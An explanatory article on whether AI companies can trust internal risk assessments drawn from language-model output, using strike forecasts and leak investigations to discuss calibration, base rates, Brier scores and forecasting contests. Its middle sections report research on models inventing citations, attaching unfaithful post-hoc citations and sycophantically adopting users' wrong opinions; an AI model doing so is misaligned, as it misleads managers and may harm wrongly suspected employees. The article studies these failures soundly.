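# Can AI Companies Trust Internal Risk Assessments Based on Model Outputs?

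## What it means to base a risk assessment on model output

A risk assessment is a judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, meant to guide a decision. Employers assess the risk of fire and fraud, and they also assess people, such as by judging who leaked a document, whom to lay off, whether workers may strike or who may pose a threat. AI companies use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help with such questions. Model output is any text, score or ranking that an AI model produces, whether or not the model used retrieved records to produce it. A claim in that output becomes a verified fact only when someone confirms it against a source that does not depend on the model, such as a record or a witness.

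In a hypothetical example, a language model writes a memo for a manager at an AI company whose offices rely on contract security guards. The memo includes the line "Walkout this week, 80% likely; guards have voted to strike."

### Fact, inference and forecast

The line joins two claims that need different treatment. The manager can call the union today and find out whether the guards have voted. The claim about the walkout is a forecast, a probability given to an event that has not yet been settled, so the manager can score it only when the week is over. Because only a semicolon separates the two claims, it is easy to forget that confirming the vote makes a walkout more likely but does not confirm it.

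A strike can start more than two weeks after the vote to authorise it, as happened in San Francisco. Jones (2026) reported in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* that guards met on Wednesday 2 September to authorise a strike. They walked out on Friday 18 September, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026). If a model had written the memo on the evening of the vote, the manager could have confirmed the vote at once, but every guard would still have been at work a week later.

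An inference is a conclusion about something already true or false, drawn from evidence that falls short of proving it. *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent's essay for American intelligence analysts, distinguishes inferences from facts and forecasts with the example of an officer briefing from aerial photographs. The officer reports as fact that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, because the camera recorded it. The officer infers that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, because every aircraft parked there is military. Somebody knows whether it is, but the officer does not. The officer's forecast is that the country may later lengthen the runway, which perhaps nobody alive can know, since its leaders may not have decided.

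The memo also contains an inference, though a less visible one. A manager who reads "Guards have voted" may assume that the company's own guards are among them. In the San Francisco case, the union said the vote covered roughly 14,000 guards at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that they work for staffing agencies, not the technology companies. Jones described a gathering of about 80 guards and union representatives. The manager could find out whether the vote covers the guards at a particular front desk and how many guards took part, but is inferring both until they ask.

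*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies (ODNI), requires analysts to keep underlying information distinct from their assumptions and judgments. Following that rule would make the memo much easier to check, because it would need a separate sentence for each claim: the union announced a strike vote on Wednesday; the vote probably covers the guards at this building; the chance of a walkout by Sunday is 80%.

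### Four steps from evidence to decision

When a company bases a risk assessment on a memo written by a model, the model receives evidence and writes a claim, a manager interprets the claim, and the company makes a decision. Any of these steps can fail even if the others go well.

A model can reason soundly from the evidence it receives and still give a bad answer if that evidence is one-sided. For example, it might receive a contractor's warning of a walkout and nothing from the union. The same gap also arises without a model. Anthropic sent San Francisco staff home in August 2026 because of such a warning, and *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the union denied having authorised or threatened a strike that week.

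A risk assessment based on model output can claim more than the evidence supports. When a model writes "80%", the number is generated text like the words around it. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people talk when they are sure, but not how often those people are right. Asking for words instead of numbers does not solve this problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability words much as people do, but that the probabilities they attach to those words are distorted.

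A manager can misread the likelihood stated in a risk assessment. Kent recalls that a US intelligence estimate of March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65-35 in favour, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their odds ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

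A number removes that ambiguity but leaves others. In ODNI's table of approved terms, "likely" covers 55 to 80% and "very likely" covers 80 to 95%, so two people could report the memo's 80% in different words and both be following the table. A likelihood also doesn't show how good the evidence is. One model could write "80%" after reading a single news article, and another could write the same after reading the whole bargaining record. The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence because readers mix them up. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and stop looking for evidence against it, can also distort the assessment at this step.

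The manager can understand an accurate estimate and still make the wrong decision. An 80% chance of a walkout may be enough reason to let staff work from home for two days, but it would be a poor reason to ask the contractor to remove the guards who organised the vote.

### Where the answer comes from, and what a citation adds

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. Which continuations are likely depends on patterns stored in the model's parameters during training. If it is given no documents, the model has only those patterns and the user's question to draw on. A model trained last spring has no information about a vote held last Wednesday, but it can still produce a fluent sentence about it.

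Many workplace systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation. A search component finds passages that seem relevant, and the software gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer, often citing a passage by number after each sentence. The answer can include recent news, and readers can check the cited passages. But the model also generates the citation numbers, so a cited passage may not support the sentence it is attached to.

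A claim's provenance is the trail back to its evidence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful if the model relied on the passage when it wrote the sentence. A citation can be correct without being faithful, because a model may answer from memory and then attach whatever passage fits. The researchers found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

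Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. An ordinary instruction-tuned model switched its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web.

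Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found similar evidence inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, they swapped internal signals between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one to find which signals triggered a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. Both 2026 experiments used small open models of seven or eight billion parameters, so the percentages are a weak guide to the larger systems a company would probably buy, but the distinction between being correct and being faithful applies to models of any size.

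Suppose the memo has a citation after "guards have voted to strike". The manager can open the link to check whether the article exists and reports a vote, but that doesn't show whether the article is right. If the reporter was relaying the union's account, the manager still has to ask the union for the tally. No article can verify the 80% figure. An unfaithful citation makes this worse, because if the figure came from a loose association between strike votes and strikes rather than from the article, the manager can't tell whether a correction to the article should change the figure.

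### Scoring the 80%

The figure can be checked before the week is out against a base rate, which is how common something is in a group before anyone considers evidence about the individual case. *Counting strike threats* (2018), a letter in Monthly Labor Review from the political scientist Robert Ovetz, counted 134 reported strike threats in the United States between 2012 and 2016. The parties settled 97 of them without a strike, so at most 37, or about 28%, ended in one. The base rate depends a good deal on the group chosen. *New Measures of the Propensity to Strike during Contract Negotiations, 1971–1980* (Gramm, 1987) examined 6,046 negotiations in large bargaining units and found strikes in 13.25%.

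Raising the probability of a strike from 28% to 80% takes evidence about ten times as likely to appear when a strike is coming as when it is not. Starting from 13.25%, it takes evidence about 26 times as likely. The vote supplies some of that evidence, but it can't count in full when starting from 28%, because a formal vote is one of the things that makes a dispute a reported threat. Both rates also cover a strike at any time, while the memo specifies this week. Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* cites a Cornell University count of 298 strikes nationwide that year, fewer than six a week. The 80% estimate could still be right, but supporting it takes stronger evidence than the vote, such as an announced date.

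When the week ends, the manager can score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score: take the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the forecasts. For N forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes o, that is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. For a single forecast the possibilities are these:

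| Forecast | Score if the guards walk out | Score if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 |

Someone who knows nothing can answer 50% every time and get a Brier score of 0.25, so a useful forecaster must score lower than that. If events forecast at 80% happen with frequency q, the average score is 0.04q + 0.64(1 − q), or 0.64 − 0.6q, which is below 0.25 only when q is above 0.65. A model that forecasts 80% for events that happen 60% of the time therefore does worse than someone who always answers 50%. If only 28% of the walkouts it forecast at 80% happened, it would average about 0.47, whereas forecasting 28% for each of them would average about 0.20.

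The measure comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. His version adds up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1. In his worked example, it rained on three days out of ten. The forecaster's skill is the difference between the 0.19 they scored and the 0.42 they would have scored by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day.

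One quiet week would not refute the memo, because events given an 80% chance should fail to happen about one time in five. The manager needs a record of past forecasts and their outcomes to check calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and results. Calibration is different from discrimination, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that having one does not guarantee the other. The clerk who always writes "28%" may be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts can't help anyone identify which buildings are most at risk.

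Language models can have the opposite problem. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, with half of the hypotheses true by design. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones much better than chance, but neither had a significantly better Brier score than a constant guess of 50%. Their stated probabilities were too low. By contrast, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found overconfident stated probabilities on forecasting questions. The correction a manager needs to make to a model's probabilities therefore depends on the model and the kind of question, and finding it requires scored results on questions of that kind.

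### Three questions inside "trusted"

The question of whether the manager can trust the memo combines three questions: whether the assessment is accurate, whether other people can check it, and whether it is good enough for this decision.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, similarly distinguished a forecast's quality, how well it matches what happened, from its value, how much it benefits people who act on it. He also asked for consistency, meaning that forecasters report what they actually judge. Consistency is hard to apply to a model because its stated probability is usually the only judgment a manager can see, so it matters more whether outsiders can check the work.

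A risk assessment can be accurate without being checkable, and the reverse is also possible. A model might have an excellent record of predicting strikes and still give an 80% probability that nobody can trace to any evidence. Another might link every sentence to a real document and still end with a worthless estimate. The good record may be enough for a security manager planning next week's rota. But an employee accused of leaking needs specific evidence to dispute, such as a record of door entries, and a model's general success rate doesn't provide any.

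Whether a forecast is good enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Palmer and Richardson (2014) set out the standard rule in *Decisions, decisions…!*. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Suppose an unguarded office would cost the company $100,000. Sending staff home costs $20,000, so the threshold is 20%. The manager should do it whether the true chance is the memo's 80% or the base rate of 28%, so the memo's accuracy hardly matters. Hiring replacement guards costs $60,000, which raises the threshold to 60%. The manager should hire them if the chance is 80% but not if it is 28%, so the memo may not be reliable enough for this decision.

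The rule needs values for both C and L, and the threshold it gives depends on whose harms are counted. If a company closes an office as a precaution, it bears the harm of a false alarm. But when it suspends a suspected leaker, most of the harm from a mistake falls on the person suspended. A company that counts only harm to itself will then set a low threshold for suspension and treat weak assessments as good enough to act on.

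## Why a confident assessment can be wrong

A threshold for acting is useful only if the probability a manager compares with it is reliable, and a language model can make a confident claim with almost no evidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Researchers call this kind of error a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

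### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It rarely misspells words, because spelling follows patterns it can learn from examples. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday isn't in the training text, the model can only produce a plausible date.

The paper makes this precise by turning writing into a yes-or-no test. Any model can work as a classifier that sorts true statements from false ones if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. For facts without a pattern, a simple count gives an estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should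 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts it saw once indicates how many it never saw. The bound holds for models whose probabilities match the text they learned from, which is roughly what pretraining produces. A leaker's identity is harder to get right than a birthday, since it normally appears nowhere in the training text.

In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to give better answers, and they judge progress largely by test scores. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is at least 0 and below 1. A model with probability p of being right can expect this many points for answering:

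p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering helps only above 75% confidence. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If wrong answers lose nothing, t is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better on average than a blank when the search finds nothing.

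In a leak investigation, a manager might give the model a download log that isn't enough to identify who sent the file, then ask who sent it. The model might guess and output a person's name instead of "the log doesn't show this".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper that Nature published in April 2026, tests four leading models from 2025. The researchers stated the reward for abstaining in each question. The models abstained more often as the reward rose, but at the levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than a system that never answered.

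### Disagreement about the cause

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, continues patterns in text and has no internal means of detecting that a statement lacks a basis, so better grading can only change how the errors look. Their evidence is a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm, which prevented every false answer in their tests. Such a filter would do that whatever caused the false answers, so the result doesn't settle the dispute, though it does support checking claims outside the model.

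*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers a stronger objection. Guo and Li consider a model that must store a list of true facts scattered among far more plausible falsehoods, without enough memory to store them perfectly. They prove that, under the usual measure of error, the model uses its memory best by giving every true fact high confidence and some of the falsehoods exactly the same confidence. This holds even with perfect data and ideal training. No confidence cutoff can then remove those falsehoods without also removing true facts. The theorem covers facts that a model has to memorise, and Guo and Li note that looking facts up eases the memory limit. A manager therefore has good reason to give the model the door records rather than rely on what it learned in training.

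Direct tests of the incentive account have given mixed results. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models saved at successive stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the three original base models, which fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be largest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. The models may just have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Under either explanation, a manager who tells a model to "add sources" without giving it any documents may get invented sources.

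Stating the required confidence in the prompt may have little effect on how often a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on small open models of three to eight billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the number. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method meant to make models follow such numbers, after an earlier attempt had failed. A manager who writes "name someone only if you are 90% sure" shouldn't assume that the 90% has any effect until someone has tested the model in use.

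### "Is she the leaker?" and "Who had access?"

The manager's wording can also introduce errors. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user appears to hold. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion attached. The most harmful wording presented a wrong opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It cut average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. A security team that has already discussed a suspect would naturally write "we think". A wrong opinion credited to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 0.16, and one that the user was "not very sure" about had the least effect. Claiming expertise or saying that the answer was for a very important project made little difference. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better, but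 every model followed some of them.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) uses a theoretical model to connect this tendency to hallucination. In the model, an evaluator compares answers and rewards the one that seems better informed. A system without the relevant information is more likely to be rewarded if it gives an answer the evaluator is already inclined to accept. If post-training works like this, invented answers will tend to match what the reader expects, which makes them harder to notice.

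A plain question such as "Is she the leaker?" seems to do less harm than a prompt that states an opinion. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' answers moved when matched prompts pushed them towards an answer or away from it. More certain wording generally moved the answers further. Commands had the most consistent effect, and questions often had the weakest. By that measure, "Treat her as the leaker and write up the case" is probably worse than the plain question.

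The bare question is still a problem because it singles out one person before anyone has compared her with the others. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes social pressure from a false assumption inside a question, which a model may accept and reason from. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" with "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" A proper answer to the first has to reject the premise that eating the seeds is harmful. "Why did she leak it?" likewise assumes that she leaked it, and "Is she the leaker?" is a milder version of the same problem.

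Naming a suspect may also affect which evidence a model looks for. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), eleven models tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and learning whether each one fitted. The models often proposed sets that would confirm the rule they had guessed, though they would have learned more from sets that broke it. Instructions to counter this habit raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. None of these experiments involved a leak, but a model with access to company files could make the same mistake by collecting records of one employee's late-night downloads without checking how many of her colleagues had downloaded the same files.

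Access records can list everyone who opened a leaked document, so a suspect can be compared with the others on the list. If 40 people opened it and one of them leaked it, the fact that she opened it gives her a one-in-40 chance of being the leaker until other evidence sets her apart. The records can also miss the leaker, who may have read the document on a colleague's screen.

A neutral question also can't correct for a one-sided file. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines models that predict criminal verdicts from statements of facts that prosecutors wrote to justify guilt. The models lean towards guilty verdicts as a result, so the researchers add an agent that argues for the defence. If a security team already suspects someone, its summary could bias an assessment in the same way.

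Telling a model to be impartial is a less reliable remedy. When Bhalla and Gligorić added "Do not be sycophantic" to their prompts, some models improved a little and others became more sycophantic. Worked examples that led the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite were much more effective, bringing sycophancy close to zero in most models. The manager could use the same idea by asking for the best case that somebody else sent the file.

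### When leakers are rare

Even a tool with low error rates can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a company runs a tool on all 5,000 of its staff, five of whom are leakers. If the tool catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it will flag about 100 innocent people and four or five leakers.

| Group | Leakers | Others | Total | Share who are leakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
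| All staff | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged once | 4.5 | 99.9 | 104.4 | 4.3% |
| Flagged again by an independent check | 4.05 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 67% |
| Flagged again by a check that repeats half of the false flags | 4.05 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 7.5% |

The last column gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real. After one screening it is about 4%, so roughly 100 of the 104 flagged people, or about 96%, are false positives. A manager who hears that the tool wrongly flags only 2% of innocent staff may mistake that figure for the share of flagged people who are innocent, and conclude that a flagged person is 98% likely to be guilty.

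The result is easier to understand as odds. Before anyone is flagged, the odds that a given employee is the leaker are 1 to 999. A flag is 45 times as likely for a leaker as for anyone else (90% divided by 2%), so it changes the odds to 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22. The tool does much better on a shorter list. If the company runs it only on the 40 people who opened the document, one of whom leaked it, a flagged person has about a 54% chance of being the leaker. This is another advantage of asking first who had access.

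### Checking a second time

A second flag multiplies the odds by 45 again, to about 2 to 1, but only if the second check is independent of the first, meaning that it wrongly flags just 2% of the innocent people whom the first one flagged. A check by the same model on the same evidence is unlikely to meet that condition. If the model flagged an innocent engineer because she downloads files at night, her downloads will look just as suspicious the second time. If the second answer always matches the first, the positive predictive value stays at 4%. A check that repeats half of the first check's false flags raises it to only 7.5%.

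Asking the same model twice can still expose some mistakes. A model that gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts is plainly guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested a procedure in which a model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The procedure removes errors that vary between attempts, but it can't detect a misreading the model repeats every time or an error in the log itself.

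Switching to another company's model may leave the same errors in place. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more on their errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

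*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found the same pattern in 37 models that took a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. The answer key may be wrong in a few of these cases, but that wouldn't explain the wider agreement between pairs of models.

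A second check adds much more when it uses different evidence from the first. A door record may show that the engineer was out of the building when someone printed the document, or the reporter's copy may carry a watermark from another person's file. Either could clear her even if every model that reads the download log flags her as suspicious.

### The threshold for acting

Whether 67% is enough depends on what the company plans to do. Let H be the harm of acting wrongly and B the benefit of acting rightly, both measured against doing nothing. If the suspicion is true with probability p, acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. Acting is worthwhile when

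pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p > H/(H + B).

This is the test-scoring rule in another form. If a right answer earns B and a wrong one loses H, the penalty per point is H/B and the threshold t is H/(H + B). The earlier cost-loss rule for precautions, C/L, is the special case where H = C and B = L − C.

Suppose that someone has threatened an office, and that closing it for two days does 1 unit of harm if the threat is empty and 9 units of good if it is real. The threshold for closing it is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If dismissing a suspected leaker does 4 units of harm when the person is innocent and 1 unit of good when the person is guilty, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

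Neither result from the leak example reaches 80%. Dismissing everyone with one flag would gain the company 4.5 units from removing leakers and lose it about 400 from dismissing innocent people. Dismissing only the six people with two independent flags would gain it about 4 and lose it about 8. A single flag could still justify a milder step, such as looking at someone's door records. At 4.3%, this is worthwhile if the harm to an innocent person is less than about 1/22 of the benefit of checking a leaker.

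Choosing H and B is difficult. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies that H is at least ten times B, which puts the threshold at 91% or higher. People can debate these values when they are stated openly rather than hidden inside a model's recommendation to "dismiss".

The rule also needs a calibrated p. A claim that a model rates 85% likely shouldn't pass an 80% threshold if such claims are true only half the time. Moon tried correcting models' probabilities against known answers and applying the threshold outside the model. At a 50% threshold, this worked better than letting the model decide. But when Moon applied a correction from one set of questions to another, it did worse than the model's own decisions at a 75% threshold. A correction that works on trivia may not work for leaks, and few companies have enough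 solved leak cases to calculate one that does.

### Errors that nobody sees

Companies also learn less from their past decisions than it may seem, because those decisions determine which outcomes they observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees how well candidates perform only if it hires them. Dismissal creates the same gap, because someone fired as a likely future leaker cannot show that they would have kept the company's secrets. If the person is accused of a past leak, whether they leaked is a matter of fact, but the company may stop investigating once they have left.

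Suppose the company dismisses all 104 people the tool flagged. This removes four or five of the five leakers and the leaks nearly stop, so managers may conclude that the tool works. They can't tell from the drop in leaks that about 100 of the people they dismissed were innocent.

Investigating the flagged people before dismissing anyone would expose the false positives, but not the leakers whom the tool had missed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, so estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be misleading. The company could also investigate a random sample of unflagged employees, but leakers are so rare that a sample of 100 would have only about a 1% chance of including one, and the company would be investigating 100 people whom it had no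 reason to suspect.

The gap can also affect the next tool. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes estimates how likely an event is among people whom somebody had already judged to be risky, which is narrower than what its users intend to measure. If the company also records each dismissal as a confirmed leak, the new model will learn whom managers tend to suspect, and it will appear accurate because it agrees with them.

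A precaution can also hide errors by preventing the event it was meant for. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that someone will carry out a threat against an office, the company closes the office for two days, and nobody comes. The threat may have been empty, or the closure may have deterred the person. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 in both cases, even though it may have been right about what would have happened with the office open. A strike forecast is easier to score, because guards can still walk out when staff are working from home. But it becomes harder to score if the company responds by persuading the contractor to raise the guards' pay. For the threatened office, the company would have to look for evidence that the closure couldn't affect, such as whether the person had already bought a ticket to the city.

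## How accurate model forecasts and factual claims are when scored

Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem of hidden outcomes. The organisers publish each question with a deadline, collect probabilities and score them when the answer is known. Forecasts posted on a website also rarely change what happens. The best AI systems now do about as well in these tournaments as the best human forecasters, though they were clearly behind in mid-2025.

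### Three contests between people and machines

The forecasting website Metaculus holds a Cup each season that anyone can enter. It has about fifty questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), and entrants earn points by assigning a higher probability than other entrants to what happened. No AI had won a Cup before the one that ended in September 2026, in which AI systems took the first two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

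With so few questions, luck affects the order of finish. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a bot called laertes led on 20 August with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588 and the bots cassi and manticAI with 557 and 533. Mantic's bot went on to win, according to Eclibra's *Мantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов* (2026). An AI agent wrote that article, and the headline wrongly calls the 676 other entrants "superforecasters", a term for people with outstanding records of scored forecasts. Metaculus (2026) invites "forecasters new and experienced", and many entrants answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, 54 of 1,130 human entrants forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, so part of a bot's lead may come from answering everything.

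FutureEval, a separate Metaculus tournament, allows a closer comparison because ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared the professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. For each question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

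score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative average means the professionals did better. The table's last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have assigned to the right answer on a question where the professionals assigned it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when professionals give 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
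| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which corresponds to about 62% in the last column. A company that buys a forecasting bot without seeing its record therefore shouldn't expect it to perform like the top ten bots.

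The third contest is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which perfect foresight earns 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. The index figures below come from Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

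| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

A manager who asks an ordinary chatbot a question therefore gets an answer closer in accuracy to the public's than to a superforecaster's. The specialised systems search for news, break a question into parts and combine forecasts from several models. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), ordinary models are only about six months behind these systems.

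The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems answer newer questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concedes that the statistical adjustment used to compare them "grows less reliable over time". Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. FutureEval avoids the problem of old forecasts because its professionals answer new questions each season. That contest also ended in a tie, so the best systems are probably close to the best people on public questions that resolve within months.

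### Forecasting without a market price

Some of the accuracy on ForecastBench comes from other people's forecasts. The prompt for a market question includes a recent price from the market where the question originated, and that price is a decent forecast. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that a forecaster who copied this price would score 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, though the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI came close.

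ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is little better than answering 50% every time. These models lack the search tools that contest entrants use, so a specialised system would probably score above 51.5 without the price. But a plain chatbot asked who leaked a memo at one company has no market price to use, because there is no market on that question.

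The Financial Times tested an AI forecasting system on US central bank decisions, and the system only matched the market. Good Judgment reports that, in explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Models have a clearer advantage on questions that software generates from data, where it helps to look up figures and find base rates. In July 2026, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for these questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A model with ten years of staffing records might therefore forecast the number of resignations next quarter quite well, but not necessarily who will resign.

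### Calibration can be poor when accuracy looks acceptable

Two forecasters can have nearly the same Brier score even when only one is well calibrated, so none of these rankings shows how well calibrated a system is.

Suppose a company asks 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to 30 of them turns out to be yes. A forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21. A model answers 95% on 40 of the questions, 24 of which turn out to be yes, and 2% on the other 60, six of which turn out to be yes. Its Brier score is 0.20. The model's forecasts contain useful information, because yes is six times as common in the first group as in the second, but its 95% should have been 60% and its 2% should have been 10%. With those corrections, its score would improve to 0.15.

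Builders of forecasting bots make corrections like this. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning entrants combine several forecasts, adjust their calibration afterwards and cap extreme probabilities. The builders can do this because they have hundreds of scored questions, but a manager reading one memo sees the uncorrected 95%.

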